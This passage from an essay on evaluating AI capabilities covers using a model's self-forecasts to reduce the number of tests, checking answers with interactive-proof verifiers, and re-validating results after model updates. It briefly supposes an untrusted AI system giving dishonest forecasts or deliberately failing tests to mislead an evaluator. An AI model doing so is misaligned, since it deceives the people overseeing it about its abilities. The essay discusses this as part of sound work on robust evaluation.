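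where $\bar Y$ is the success rate in the tests and the two $\bar f$ are the average forecasts for the pool and for the tested tasks. With $\lambda = 0$ the evaluator ignores the forecasts, and with $\lambda = 1$ she gets the calculation above.

For a very large pool and $n$ tests, the variance of this estimate is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\sigma_Y^2 - 2\lambda\,\sigma_{Yf} + \lambda^2\sigma_f^2\right),$$

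where $\sigma_Y^2$ and $\sigma_f^2$ are the variances of the outcomes and forecasts and $\sigma_{Yf}$ is their covariance. The best weight is $\lambda = \sigma_{Yf}/\sigma_f^2$, which reduces the variance to

$$\frac{\sigma_Y^2}{n}\,(1-\rho^2),$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between forecast and outcome. Without forecasts the variance is $\sigma_Y^2/n$. The evaluator can therefore get the same precision with $1-\rho^2$ times as many tests. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, derive the same factor for comparing two translation systems, with automatic quality scores in place of forecasts. They point out that even a score that tends to be high when the quality is low would save work, because only the square of the correlation matters.

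To see what current self-forecasts would save, take GPT-5.2-Codex in the study by Kaddour and colleagues, with an AUROC of 0.62 and a success rate of 35%. They did not publish a correlation, so what follows is a calculation. It assumes that the forecasts for solved tasks and for failed tasks both follow normal distributions with the same spread. The AUROC then gives the distance $d$ between the two averages, measured in standard deviations:

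$$d = \sqrt2\;\Phi^{-1}(0.62) = 1.414 \times 0.305 = 0.43,$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With a success rate of $\pi = 0.35$, the correlation is

$$\rho = \frac{d\sqrt{\pi(1-\pi)}}{\sqrt{1+d^2\pi(1-\pi)}} = \frac{0.206}{1.021} = 0.20.$$

Since $1 - 0.20^2 = 0.96$, the forecasts would reduce the number of tests needed from 100 to about 96. The same calculation for other values, still at a 35% success rate, shows how good forecasts must be to save many tests.

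| AUROC | Correlation | Tests needed instead of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 100 |
| 0.62 | 0.20 | 96 |
| 0.75 | 0.41 | 83 |
| 0.93 | 0.71 | 50 |
| 0.976 | 0.80 | 36 |

The 95% confidence interval for that AUROC ran from 0.50 to 0.75, so the true saving could be anything from nothing to about 17%.

Real forecasts are not normally distributed, but the Brier score allows a rough check without that assumption. It equals the square of the average error plus the variance of the errors. GPT-5.2-Codex scored 0.33 and its forecasts were 35 points too high on average, so the variance of its errors was about 0.33 − 0.35² = 0.21. The variance of the outcomes was 0.35 × 0.65 = 0.23. The ratio of the two variances corresponds to about 91 tests, or between 87 and 95 allowing for rounding in the published figures. By either calculation, the evaluator still has to run most of the tests.

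The formula also assumes that she knows the best weight. She has to estimate it from the same few tests, and with very few, the forecasts can make her estimate of the success rate worse. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) show in *No Free Lunch* that this risk goes away only when there are enough tests, although *PPI++* describes its method as never worse than using the tests alone. For normally distributed data and an unlimited pool, the forecasts help only if the correlation exceeds $1/\sqrt{n-2}$. At a correlation of 0.2, that takes more than 27 tests. If she splits the tests into halves to avoid estimating the weight and the success rate from the same results, she needs more than 54.

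A small pool also reduces the benefit. Under Gao and colleagues' formula, if there are only as many untested tasks as tested ones, the reduction in variance is half as large as it would be with an unlimited pool. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for planning the number of tests when the pool has a fixed size.

Other easily obtained predictions can be just as weak. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 predicted which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. For the chatbot under study, its predictions had a correlation of 0.18 with human choices, which would save about 3% of the human judgments. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) achieved a larger saving by using a small Qwen model to choose the questions for testing a larger model. On one general-knowledge benchmark,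 144 questions chosen this way gave the same precision as 200 random ones, a saving of 28%. A self-forecast would need a correlation of 0.53 to match that. The comparison is rough because the benchmarks differ, but it gives an evaluator little reason to expect a larger saving from asking the model about itself.

The method is valuable when the evaluator distrusts the system, because a dishonest forecast given before anyone chooses the tests cannot bias the estimated average. At worst, it fails to reduce the number of tests she needs. The system can still mislead her by deliberately failing the tests, but it could do that even if she had never asked for forecasts.

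### Answers that come with a proof

For some tasks, an evaluator can check each answer individually because the system can supply a proof with it. In the theory of *interactive proofs*, which Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff introduced in 1985, a *prover* tries to convince a *verifier* that a claim is true. The prover may be extremely powerful and completely untrustworthy. The verifier is a short, efficient program that people wrote and can analyse themselves.

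Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, train a model to act as the prover. The model gives an answer $y$ to an input $x$, the verifier may ask it questions about that answer, and the verifier then accepts or rejects. A good verifier has two properties. *Completeness* means that there is an honest prover that can always get a correct answer accepted. *Soundness* means that for every input, every wrong answer and every possible prover,

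$$\Pr[\text{the verifier accepts}] \le s,$$

where $s$ is a small number. A more capable or more deceptive prover has no better chance than this of passing off a wrong answer.

Their example is the greatest common divisor of two numbers, the largest number that divides both. A model claims that the greatest common divisor of 212 and 159 is 53 and offers the numbers 1 and −1 as proof. The verifier checks that 53 divides both numbers and that

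$$1\times 212 + (-1)\times 159 = 53.$$

The division shows that 53 is a common divisor, and the equation shows that it is the largest, because anything that divides both 212 and 159 must also divide their difference. If the model answers 51, the verifier rejects it because 51 does not divide 212. If the model answers 1, which divides both numbers, no coefficients will work, since any combination of 212 and 159 is a multiple of 53. For this task $s$ is zero, so the verifier never accepts a wrong answer.

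Other proofs require the verifier to question the prover. Shu and colleagues give the example of a prover who claims that two networks are different. If the networks are railway maps with numbered stations, the claim is that no renumbering would make them match. Nobody knows a short written proof that works for all such claims. But the verifier can secretly pick one map at random, randomly renumber its stations and ask the prover which map it came from. A sufficiently powerful prover can always tell if the networks are different, but if they are the same it can only guess, and is right half the time. The chance of guessing correctly 23 times in a row is about one in 8.4 million, so 23 correct answers make the verifier nearly certain of something it might not have been able to work out itself.

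Amit and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, to find greatest common divisors and tested it on 1,000 new pairs of numbers. It was right 99.8% of the time when trained only to answer. When trained on answers and proofs, it was right 98.8% of the time but proved only 60.3% of its answers. Adding intermediate steps of the calculation to the training examples raised the share it proved to 96.0%, and it was right 98.6% of the time. An answer is rejected if the model fails to prove it, even if the answer is correct. About two thirds of the answers that the verifier rejected in this last case were correct.

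Each of these proofs covers only one answer, so the proof about 212 and 159 doesn't guarantee that the model will be right about the next pair. The 96.0% is an ordinary test result, averaged over numbers chosen in one particular way, and it could be much lower for larger numbers. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) draws the same distinction between soundness, which has to hold against every prover, and the model's ability to convince the verifier, which researchers measure over a particular range of inputs. Proving the capability itself would require a proof that covers every input. Mathematicians have one for Euclid's method of finding the greatest common divisor, but Amit and colleagues do not offer one for their network.

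Still, a user with a good verifier may not need a description of the capability. She can give the model every task, keep the answers it proves and do the rest another way. Failed attempts take time and computing, but a wrong answer will mislead her only with probability $s$. A verifier also makes each behavioural test easier for an evaluator to score.

The drawback is that someone has to write the verifier, which requires an exact definition of a correct answer. This is possible for much of mathematics and for some properties of software, but not for a letter of condolence. An exchange of messages also can't prove a physical fact, such as whether yoghurt is cold. Amit and colleagues also had to train a separate model for each ability. General-purpose agents can now attempt many kinds of proof, but GPT-5.6 Sol passed only about 21 of the 40 problems requiring several rounds of questions in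 Shu and colleagues' benchmark.

*Trust but Verify* (2026) explains why the guarantees may fail when a second language model replaces the missing verifier. The second model may reject a valid argument or overlook a flaw, especially near the limit of its own knowledge, so the procedure keeps the form of an interactive proof without the soundness that the original verifier provided. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult expert questions, the second model's verdicts were little better than chance at separating reliable answers from unreliable ones.

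### When an answer goes out of date

An answer about a capability, or a test of it, applies to the model, tools and instructions in use at the time. Shu and colleagues' benchmark explicitly scores the whole agent, including the software that connects the model to its tools. The same model may do much worse without a tool, and "I can't open spreadsheets" may become false when someone installs a program that reads them. An evaluator should therefore record the model version, tools, instructions, time limit and number of attempts with every answer.

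Some answers take fewer tests to renew after an update than others. To renew a "there is" claim, she repeats the witness, which takes one run if results don't vary. Rerunning a collection of old witnesses is a quick check for lost abilities. A claim about all deliveries needs a new random sample, unless she can put a bound on how much has changed, as the reassessment method for updated agents tries to do. Denials deserve the most suspicion, because better tools and instructions can turn failures into successes without any change to the model.

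She can sometimes carry over an old result by comparing the two versions. Suppose 59 clean deliveries supported a failure rate below 5% for the old robot. She then gives both versions the same 149 randomly chosen deliveries in a simulator, and they behave identically every time. At the same 95% confidence level, the versions differ on fewer than 2% of deliveries, so the new robot fails on fewer than 7%. Either estimate could be wrong, so her confidence in the combined figure is only 90%. This comparison is worth doing when deliveries are easy to simulate but hard to judge, since she never has to decide whether any of the 149 went well. If they are easy to judge, she should test the new version itself, because 149 clean runs would support a failure rate below 2%.

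Corrections to self-forecasts also become unreliable when the model is updated. If the old model's forecasts were 36 points too high, subtracting 36 points from the new model's forecasts could make them worse, since the update may have changed its ability, its confidence or both. The evaluator needs a new random sample to measure the new error. Proofs of individual answers, however, remain valid after any update because checking them doesn't depend on the model. An example is the verifier's check that 53 is the greatest common divisor of 212 and 159.
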